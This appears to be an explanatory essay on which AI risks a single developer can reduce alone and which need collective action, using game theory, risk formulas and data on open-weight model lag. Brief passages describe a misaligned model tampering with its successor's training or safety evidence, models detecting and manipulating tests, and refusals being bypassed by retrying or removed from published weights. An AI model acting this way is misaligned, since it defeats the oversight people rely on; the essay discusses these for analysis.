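# Which AI risks one developer can reduce alone, and which need collective action

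## The four kinds of risk and the problem of acting alone

Companies that train advanced AI models can reduce some of the dangers by taking care with their own products. Other dangers depend on what many companies, governments and users do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rebuilt its safety policy around this difference in February 2026. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the overall level of catastrophic risk from AI depends on several developers, so one company's restraint cannot determine it. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the same sentence.

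Whether that is a sound argument or a convenient excuse depends on the risk. If a company's chatbot gives its own users dangerously wrong medical advice, the company can fix the chatbot, and its rivals' conduct has no bearing on the matter. If five other models will supply the same weapon recipe, a refusal by the sixth may achieve very little. "Catastrophic risk" lumps such cases together, so anyone who wants to judge what a developer owes the public has to take the lump apart. (A developer here is a company that trains advanced AI models. Much of the literature says "lab" and means the same.)

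"We cannot do this alone" can also mean two different things. The first is that the company lacks the means. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. RAND judged that no one could yet meet its highest security standard, which is designed to stop the most capable state hackers, and that meeting it would probably take help from the national security community. The second is that the company has the means but would lose ground to less careful rivals by using them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research centre on AI governance, identifies this second claim as the main justification for rewriting the policy. The claim is about incentives, and explaining it takes some economics, which comes after the kinds of risk.

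### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structural harm

**Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Anthropic's policy, for instance, covers the case where a model gives someone with an undergraduate science degree enough help to make and release a biological weapon.

**Misalignment** occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. For example, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with its successor's training, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe.

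**An accident** is harm from error, misconfiguration or unforeseen interaction that nobody sought. A self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

**Structural harm** arises from how AI changes incentives, markets and institutions, even when each system works as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give an example from nuclear strategy. Suppose AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, which were safe because nobody could find them. The second state now fears losing its ability to strike back, so it has a reason to strike first in a crisis. War could follow even though nobody misused the tracking system and it worked as intended.

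The split into misuse, accident and structure comes from the same article. In 2019, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus on the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The misuse label also implies that changing one malicious person's motives or access would have prevented the harm, and the accident label implies that making one engineer more careful would have. They argued that in many situations such changes would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

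That counterfactual matters more here than the labels do. The single agent in the misuse story is the *user*. When a developer shuts a malicious user out of its own model, the user loses access to one product, but whether this limits what they can do depends on what else is available. So it doesn't follow that a developer can handle misuse and accidents alone and that only structural harm needs collective action.

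Misalignment is listed separately from accidents here because the ordinary remedy for accidents, which is to test more and fix what breaks, is weaker against a system that can recognise the test. A faulty brake behaves the same on the test track as on the road, but a misaligned model might not, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition of accidents, AI systems behaving in unintended ways, would include misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, still groups risks broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but it treats reliability and loss of control separately under malfunctions.

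The kinds of risk can overlap, as they did when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed the vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident, since nobody sought it, but it also had a structural cause because competition and career incentives made it more likely. Better engineers might have helped, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant, but so might rules holding every company's cars to the same braking requirement.

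*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on their article, accepts this kind of overlap and notes that reserving "structural" for cases where structural causes are especially important makes the category's boundaries vague. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Under the definitions above, negligence counts as an accident because the test is whether anyone sought the harm, regardless of who is to blame. When a case has two causes, as Uber's did, it is better to ask who could remove each cause than to argue over the label.

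### The developers in December 2026

How much one company's choice matters depends on which other companies are building similar models. Only a few are at the frontier, where the most capable models are built. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as the other notable American model makers. The mid-November ranking in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) fits that description. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

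China has many more. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad. By Gul's count, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax also maintain their own models, as do the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. China is also a major source of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

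*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, because the measure leaves out models that companies keep for their own use. The gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Either way, a precaution that only the three leaders take covers the newest abilities for some months, and after that only part of the market.

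Many of these companies publish a safety policy on how they will handle severe risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The developer usually promises to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar ones. These policies were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require them.

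### Why each company might choose less care than all of them want

A company that sells an unsafe product pays for only part of the damage, through lost customers, lawsuits and fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with bad brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. Economists call harm to people outside the sale a *negative externality*, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. AI makes the problem worse for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns, so damage of ten times a company's worth costs it no more than damage that just bankrupts it.

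The reverse of this is the *public good*, something that no one can stop others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including rivals that did nothing to help, and the developer that paid for it can't charge them.

When developers also compete, the result can be a *collective action problem*, in which each party does better by not contributing although all would be better off if all contributed. In a simple example with invented numbers, developers A and B share a market worth 10 and get 5 each if they move at equal speed. If only one skips safety work, it moves faster and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Each developer that skips safety work also creates an expected loss of 2 for both companies, because a disaster at either would drive away customers and damage trust across the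 whole industry.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, going fast earns A 6 instead of 5. If B is fast, going fast earns A 1 instead of 0. So A goes fast in either case, and B reasons the same way. They end in the bottom right corner with 1 each, although both would have had 5 if both had been careful. That corner is the only *equilibrium*, meaning an outcome from which neither can gain by changing its own choice. In general, suppose going fast wins a developer $g$ from its rival but adds risk that lowers both developers' payoffs by $r$. Both then go fast whenever $g > r$, and each ends up $2r$ worse off than if both had been careful. Here $g$ is 3 and $r$ is 2. The two companies finish level, as they would have at the slower pace, but with more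 dangerous products.

Trust alone does not solve the problem in this version, because A still gains 1 by cheating even if it is certain that B will be careful. Reassurance can do more under the slightly looser definition that Askell and colleagues use, which requires only that each company *expects* others to cut corners. Changing the payoffs in the table does solve the problem. If a court or regulator makes each fast developer pay 2 more for the risk it creates, $r$ rises to 4 and care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why drug companies, which also want to be first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation and liability have already made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

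The model can be misleading. It assumes that companies benefit from moving fast, but Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues regard as a worst case and as an assumption that could become true if everyone believes it. Finally, it covers only one round, while real companies compete repeatedly and can respond later to a rival's carelessness, although very fast progress would leave fewer chances to do so. The calls in 2026 to slow development also met the problem of acting alone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that no formal agreement to pause existed.

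The phrase "collective action problem" tends to blur the difference between what developers *want* to do and how much good one of them would do by acting anyway. The table covers only the first. Suppose each fast developer also puts an expected loss of 20 on the public, which the table leaves out because neither company bears it. If A alone switches to care, starting from the bottom right corner, A loses 1 and the public's expected loss drops from 40 to 20. This change in total risk, with everyone else's choices held fixed, is the *unilateral effect* of A's decision. It is large here, but it could be nil if B serves every dangerous customer whom A turns away. Anthropic raises a third possibility, that if a careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

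### Absolute and marginal risk, severity and tractability

A model's *absolute risk* is the total risk it poses, and its *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as the models that rivals already sell. For example, an attack might have a 1% chance of happening in a given year without AI help and a 5% chance with help from a capable model, while a second such model would give the attacker no further help. If two companies each sell one, each model adds 4 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, but none compared with a world that already has the other model. Both companies can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the chance of attack has risen from 1% to 5%. It returns to 1% only if both companies withdraw their models.

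So a marginal figure means little without its baseline, and the choice of baseline can assume the conclusion. Anthropic's current policy describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may well be unable to avoid those risks, but a government, or all the companies together, can. Anthropic does commit to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even where its marginal contribution is small, and readers need both the absolute and marginal figures.

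People also confuse *severity* with *tractability*. Severity is how much harm the risk would cause if it came about, and tractability is how much the party concerned can reduce the risk with a given amount of effort. The submarine example is about as severe as a risk can be, but a company that makes chatbots can do almost nothing about it. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy does little harm, and its developer can probably fix the problem in an afternoon.

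Even careful documents mix up how well a developer can measure a risk with how far it can reduce that risk alone. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, and for now it tests only for AI research. One reason it gives is that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. Another is that AI research is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. That is a sensible reason to start there, but it concerns measurement. A company may learn exactly how much its models speed up AI research and still be unable to slow the same work at its rivals.

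## How to test whether one developer's choice changes the total risk

Coalitions usually handle AI risks better than single companies or countries do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that some developers could have prevented them without waiting for anyone. Both statements can be true, because they concern different risks. Sorting a particular risk takes five steps:

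1. Name the harm and the path that leads to it.
2. Fix what everyone else does.
3. Compare the total risk when the developer is careful with the total risk when it is careless.
4. Add the indirect effects, such as rivals copying a safeguard.
5. State how long the answer holds.

### From a named harm to a number

The test needs a risk more specific than "misuse", such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write messages that trick people into sending money. The fraudster finds a model that will help, the model writes the messages, an email company delivers them and a victim pays. The developer controls only what its own model writes, and a fraudster it refuses can try another model. By contrast, when a chatbot gives its own user dangerously wrong medical advice, no other developer is involved.

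Some paths to harm cross risk categories that companies handle separately. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack whose effects spread until they compromise biosafety in research laboratories. A developer that tested its model only for direct help with pathogens would miss this path.

The next step is to write down what everyone else does or will probably do, including rivals, publishers of open-weight models, governments and users, and to keep it the same on both sides of the comparison. An easy mistake is to compare a world where all developers are careful with one where none are, and then credit one company with the whole difference. "Careless" should mean what the developer would realistically do otherwise, such as meeting the legal minimum, and not the worst thing it could do.

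Write $R$ for the total risk, $x_i$ for the choice of developer $i$ and $x_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone else. The unilateral effect is then

$$U_i = R(x_i = \text{careless},\; x_{-i}) - R(x_i = \text{careful},\; x_{-i}).$$

$R$ can be the probability of a disaster, or an expected number of deaths or successful attacks, as long as both terms use the same unit and cover the same period. If $U_i$ is positive, care lowers the total risk.

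The reduction in total risk becomes useful when compared with the developer's share of the harm. If a company accounts for a fifth of a risk and its care removes about a fifth of the total, that care works whatever its rivals do, and the company can usefully act alone. If the company accounts for three fifths but its care removes only a tenth of the total, something outside the company is offsetting most of the benefit, and the risk needs collective action.

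### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The size of $U_i$ depends on how developers' contributions combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases for public goods, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates with a city's defences. Let $x_i$ be the effort of builder $i$. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined effort, safety is a *sum*, $x_1 + \dots + x_n$. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest point, safety is a *weakest link*, $\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a *best shot*, $\max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

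Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems in a similar way. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book describes a spectrum from goods one country can supply to goods that need every country. For example, one country could build a system to divert an asteroid, but wiping out polio takes all of them. Slowing climate change lies in between, because it needs most large emitters but can succeed without small ones such as Monaco.

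| | Total safety depends on | Example outside AI | Closest AI case | Effect of one developer's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | Everyone's effort added together | Slowing climate change | Bad medical advice from many chatbots | Removes roughly its own share |
| **Weakest link** | The lowest effort | Eradicating polio | Dangerous help that a user needs from only one model | Almost none, unless it was the weakest |
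| **Best shot** | The highest effort | Diverting an asteroid | Discovering a safety technique that anyone can use | May do the whole job |

Adding up each developer's risk works well for accidents in separate products. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that harms such as adverse health advice probably grow with the number of people exposed. A company that protects its own users therefore reduces the total risk, even if every rival stays careless.

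The best-shot model fits research only up to the point of discovery. The research group AI Impacts (2016) used Barrett's scheme to classify the technical problem of making a superintelligent AI safe, taken "in isolation", as a "single best effort" good in a scenario where governments lead development. The qualification matters because one team can find a technique, but each developer has to apply it to its own models. If applying it takes few resources, the technique may spread without any agreement. If it makes models slower or less capable, developers face the collective action problem again.

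Misuse resembles a weakest-link problem because an attacker needs only one model that will help, but in practice many attackers never find that model or don't bother to switch. Economists call such in-between cases "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions matter more than high ones but the high ones still count. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats the weakest link as the extreme form of these goods.

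Other risks fit none of the three. Barrett has a separate category, *mutual restraint*, for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts includes in it a government's choice not to seize the benefits of superintelligent AI for its own country when it could. Conflict between AI systems from different developers is closer to another of Barrett's categories, *coordination*, where everyone has to do the same thing, as with technical standards. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares such conflict to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments considered nuclear war a catastrophe and still came close to one. Two systems could each do just what their developers want and still fail to reach a bargain, for instance because they use different standards for a fair offer. More care at one company would not fix this,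 since the two companies have to make compatible choices. Some risks also have a threshold, below which combined effort achieves little. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, although they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

The incentive to contribute also depends on how contributions combine. In a best-shot case, each developer can hope that another will do the work, whereas a developer that skimps in a weakest-link case worsens the result for everyone, itself included. Hirshleifer therefore expected less free riding with weakest links than with best shots. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this.

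In weakest-link cases, however, developers can all get stuck doing too little. In Varian's summary of Hirshleifer's results, every equal level of effort from zero up to some maximum is an equilibrium. Each developer benefits from matching the others' effort up to that maximum, but any effort beyond theirs is wasted, so a developer has no reason to act if the others do nothing. Reassuring developers that the others will act can therefore work here. It could not work in the earlier two-company table, because each company gained by cheating on a careful rival.

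### Illustrative example: five developers with separate risks

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that these risks are independent, so a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, because nobody has measured the real risks. The chance that all five avoid a disaster that year is $0.99^5$, or about 95.10%, which leaves about a 4.90% chance of at least one disaster.

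| Yearly risk at each developer | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All five at 1% | 4.90% |
| One at 0%, four at 1% | 3.94% |
| All five at 0.1% | 0.50% |

If one of five developers that contribute equally to the risk becomes perfectly safe, the total falls by 0.96 percentage points, about a fifth. That developer removes its full share of the risk but cannot make the total low alone. A less than perfect improvement at all five cuts the total by 4.40 points, more than four times as much.

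When one disaster anywhere is enough to cause the harm, small independent risks nearly add up. The total therefore depends on every developer's care, including that of a company already safer than its rivals, and not only on the weakest link. But if one company is far worse than the rest, it can account for most of the total. For example, if four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 20% chance, the total risk is 23.15%. If one of the four cuts its risk to zero, the total falls only to 22.38%. If the fifth cuts its risk to 1% instead, the total falls to 4.90%.

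Care at one company also achieves less when disaster is likely anyway. In general the unilateral effect of removing a risk $p_i$ is

$$U_i = p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j),$$

that is, the chance that this developer causes a disaster and nobody else does. At 1% each, the product is close to one and hardly matters. At 50% each, the total risk is 96.9%, and a perfectly safe developer brings it down only to 93.8%.

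A commenter on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* disputed its estimate that one developer out of three to ten accounts for a tenth to a third of the total risk. In the commenter's scenario, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough. The chance of doom is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so removing one lowers it by less than three percentage points. The post's author agreed that the estimate was too naive and said it was more accurate when the risk is smaller.

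The five-developer sum also assumes that every company can cause the disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers an alternative in which only the winner of the race can. If five developers are equally likely to win, and each would carry a 1% risk if it won, the total risk is 1%. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers it to 0.8%. But if the precautions also halve that developer's chance of winning, from 20% to 10%, the total falls only to 0.9%. Anyone who believes that a single winner will matter most therefore has to estimate how precautions affect a developer's chance of winning as well as its risk of causing a disaster.

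### Illustrative example: a hundred attackers who can switch

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people want to carry out an attack with an AI model's help, and 60 of them try developer A's model first. Each attacker who gets help from a model has a 5% chance of success. If no developer has a safeguard, the expected number of successful attacks is 5.

Developer A then installs a perfect safeguard and refuses all 60 attackers. The effect on total risk depends on *substitution*, the share of refused attackers who switch to another model that will help. If 80% switch, 48 of the 60 join the 40 who started elsewhere, leaving 88 attackers and 4.4 expected successes. The safeguard then prevents 0.6 expected successes, or 12% of the original total, even though Developer A had 60% of the attackers. If only 20% switch, 52 attackers and 2.6 expected successes remain, so the safeguard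 prevents 2.4.

The general formula is

$$U = N a p (1 - s),$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the share who start with the developer, $p$ their success rate and $s$ the share of refused attackers who switch. A company can study how well its safeguard works, but the result depends just as much on $s$, which it doesn't control and may not know. Williams and colleagues give reasons why $s$ could be well below 100%. Attackers may not know which model would help them, and moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill. They also warn that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. In that case a second careless developer would raise $p$ as well, and the formula would understate the value of a safeguard.

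The value of a safeguard also depends on who acts first. Suppose the other 40 attackers all start with a single rival, B, and no third model will help. If A acts first, with 80% switching, its safeguard prevents an expected 0.6 successful attacks. If B has already installed a perfect safeguard, 32 of its 40 attackers have moved to A, so A faces 92 attackers and can prevent all 4.6 expected successes. The same safeguard prevents more than seven times as many attacks in the second case because attackers have no other model to switch to. A small effect from acting alone today is therefore a poor reason to stop developing a safeguard that rivals might later match.

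### Effects that work through other people

In both examples nobody reacted to the careful developer. To include reactions, write $x_{-i}^{0}$ for what others do if the developer is careless and $x_{-i}^{1}$ for what they do if it is careful. The total effect is

$$T_i = R(\text{careless},\; x_{-i}^{0}) - R(\text{careful},\; x_{-i}^{1}).$$

If $U_i$ also uses $x_{-i}^{0}$ as its fixed baseline, then $T_i - U_i$ is the indirect effect. It can be larger than the direct effect, and it can be negative.

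Publishing safety techniques is the clearest way for one developer to change the total risk. If a developer publishes a better way to detect dangerous requests, its rivals can install it for less than it would cost them to invent it. But they may use the extra safety to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates this effect in a model with three competing developers. When a year of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if speed stayed the same, but it falls only to 66% because the developers speed up. For the larger improvements Gan tried, speeding up cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk. The 75% is an assumption of the scenario, not an estimate of the real danger, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that exact figure.

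The effect of a developer's *example* is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues find that most developers' safety policies cover the same threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The companies differ on where to set thresholds, how often to test and how much they promise to do. So the form of the policies seems to have spread further than any particular level of strictness. Companies can also copy looser terms. Williams and colleagues record that in October 2024 Anthropic added a broader clause on relaxing its safeguards if a rival went without them, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced similar provisions within seven months. Neither these dates nor those of the safety policies can show who influenced whom, although people often cite the policy dates as proof of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,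 calls a "race to the top".

*Hiring* can shift safety work from one company to another without adding to the total. A reputation for safety may help a company attract talented staff, as Williams and colleagues suggest. But if a safety researcher leaves a rival to join it, the rival loses what the company gains, and the total risk may rise if the rival needed the researcher more. The benefit is clearer when the company hires someone who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

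Lobbying could matter most, because a law binds rivals that wouldn't follow a developer's example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs through June 2026, reports that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the most ambitious bills failed. This supports the hope that a careful company's practice can become everyone's legal minimum, but it fits equally well with legislators passing what the industry already accepts. To claim credit, a developer would have to show that its practice was stricter than the industry's when the law was drafted, and that the law followed it.

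The risk of *speeding up rivals* counts against all this. Competitors that fall behind have a reason to cut safety work, as Askell and colleagues point out, and even a careful company can put them in that position by releasing a stronger model. Safety research can also improve capabilities. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper arguing that safety measures could be dangerous under certain assumptions, quotes a warning that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle". For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

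Jensen and colleagues find that having a safer company at the front, rather than a careless one, doesn't always help, because the effect depends on how much safer it is. In their model, giving cheaper computing power to a *much* more safety-conscious developer typically improves overall safety, but giving it to one that is only *somewhat* more safety-conscious often reduces it.

A developer that claims such effects should name who changed their behaviour, what they changed and when, and explain why they probably would not have done so anyway. It can then estimate each effect by multiplying its probability by its size. In the two-company version of the attacker example, suppose A's safeguard gives B a 10% chance of installing an equally good one that it otherwise would not have. B's safeguard would prevent the remaining 4.4 attacks, so the expected indirect effect is 0.44, which is added to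 the direct 0.6. Critics can dispute the 10% figure more easily than a general claim such as "We lead by example". Harmful effects need the same treatment, preferably from someone outside the company, because its staff have an incentive to look harder for helpful ones.

### How long the answer holds

A unilateral effect may be temporary, because rivals' next releases can end it. In the attacker example, suppose the 100 attacks are spread evenly over a year. For the first six months, no other model is nearly as easy to use, and 20% of refused attackers switch. Then a rival releases a convenient model with no safeguard, and 80% switch. Developer A's safeguard prevents 1.2 attacks in the first half of the year and 0.3 in the second, or 1.5 in all. An assessment made in January would have overestimated the year's total at 2.4 if it assumed that the 20% switching rate would last all year.

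So the answer should come with an expiry date and a list of events that would make it out of date sooner. For misuse, the obvious event is a rival's model or an open-weight model reaching the same ability without the same safeguard. For an accident inside one product, rivals' releases hardly matter, but a new version of the product does. The answer can also improve with time, as it did for A once B had closed its route.

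### Common errors

It is a mistake to treat a small share of the risk as zero. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, developer A prevents 600 expected deaths by preventing 0.6 attacks in the worse case. Small shares also add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies this as the danger of measuring each new model only against those already available.

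A company can contribute to a risk even if its unilateral effect is zero. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker exposed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by providing protection, because exposure at the other four would still have been enough. Each mine could claim that its conduct made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A zero in the formula means that acting alone would not have helped, which is a reason to act together.

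People also wrongly treat developers' failures as independent when they may share a cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 568 forecasting questions, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes.

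These errors were made on tests by models that are now old, so they don't prove that today's systems share dangerous flaws. Jo (2026) adds in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of correlation depends on the baseline. Two unconnected models will seem correlated if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Still, the evidence is strong enough that anyone who claims models' errors are independent needs to argue for it.

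Suppose half of each of the five developers' 1% risk comes from a flaw in a method they all use, which has a 0.5% chance of making them all fail at once, and the other half is independent. The total risk is then 2.96% instead of 4.90%, because the failures overlap. A developer that makes only itself safe now reduces the total by 0.49 percentage points, about half as much as before. If it also publishes a fix for the shared flaw and the other four adopt it, the total falls by another 0.49 points. Correlated failures therefore make published research more valuable relative to a developer's private precautions. They also weaken the common precaution of checking one company's model with another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to mark a weaker model's wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

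Finally, holding rivals' choices fixed is the right way to calculate $U_i$, but it gives a poor forecast because rivals respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A simplified game is only weak evidence about companies, but it would be odd if companies ignored their rivals altogether. The direction of the response is also uncertain. In Gan's model, when one of three equal developers holds back slightly, the other two slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company would be worth without it, speed up if it is less than three times, and do nothing if it is exactly three times.

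## Misuse: how long one developer's safeguards hold before rivals' models catch up

Attackers refused by one model can switch to another, so a developer's safeguards against misuse do the most good while its model is more capable than any model that would help the attacker. Current estimates of that lead range from about two to ten months. How much the lead helps depends on whether the attacker wants to break into computers or make a biological weapon.

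### What a developer controls

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer can add *classifiers*, separate programs that read a conversation and cut it off when it turns to, say, growing a dangerous virus. It can vet customers before giving them access to the riskiest abilities. It can monitor accounts, which helps against someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions. Before training, it can filter dangerous material out of the data so the model never learns it. Finally, it can protect the model's weights from theft.

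Vetting, classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer controls access to the model. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute point out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. Refusal training stays in the published model, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it. The researchers didn't need to, because when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks, a few repeat attempts were enough. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data probably lasts longer, because a user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

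### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach the same score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. Until then, anyone who wanted that level of general ability had to use a closed model. Raschka gives a lag of 93 days for 3 December, which includes the 29 days after Kimi's release in which no open-weight model did better. That figure is the age of the best ability anyone can download, so 64 days is a better guide to how long the closed developers had that level to themselves. The lag at release varies a lot, and was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

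The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, as measured by a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as high on that index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

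Two governments have run their own tests. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network requires 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older. On the long attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the same model with closed ones in both hacking and general ability.

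| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
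| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap is wider on private tests, as in Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. AISI's figures may overstate the gap, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. AISI also found that the hacking gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

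These figures only approximate the lead that matters for misuse. An open-weight model can be strong overall but lack the dangerous skill if its developer filtered the training data well. A closed model with poor safeguards can give attackers what they want long before any open-weight model does. The table includes no measurements of ability in biology, and AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities.

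### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for rivals' models to catch up. The stolen model runs without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and the thief can train away its refusals.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it cited the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

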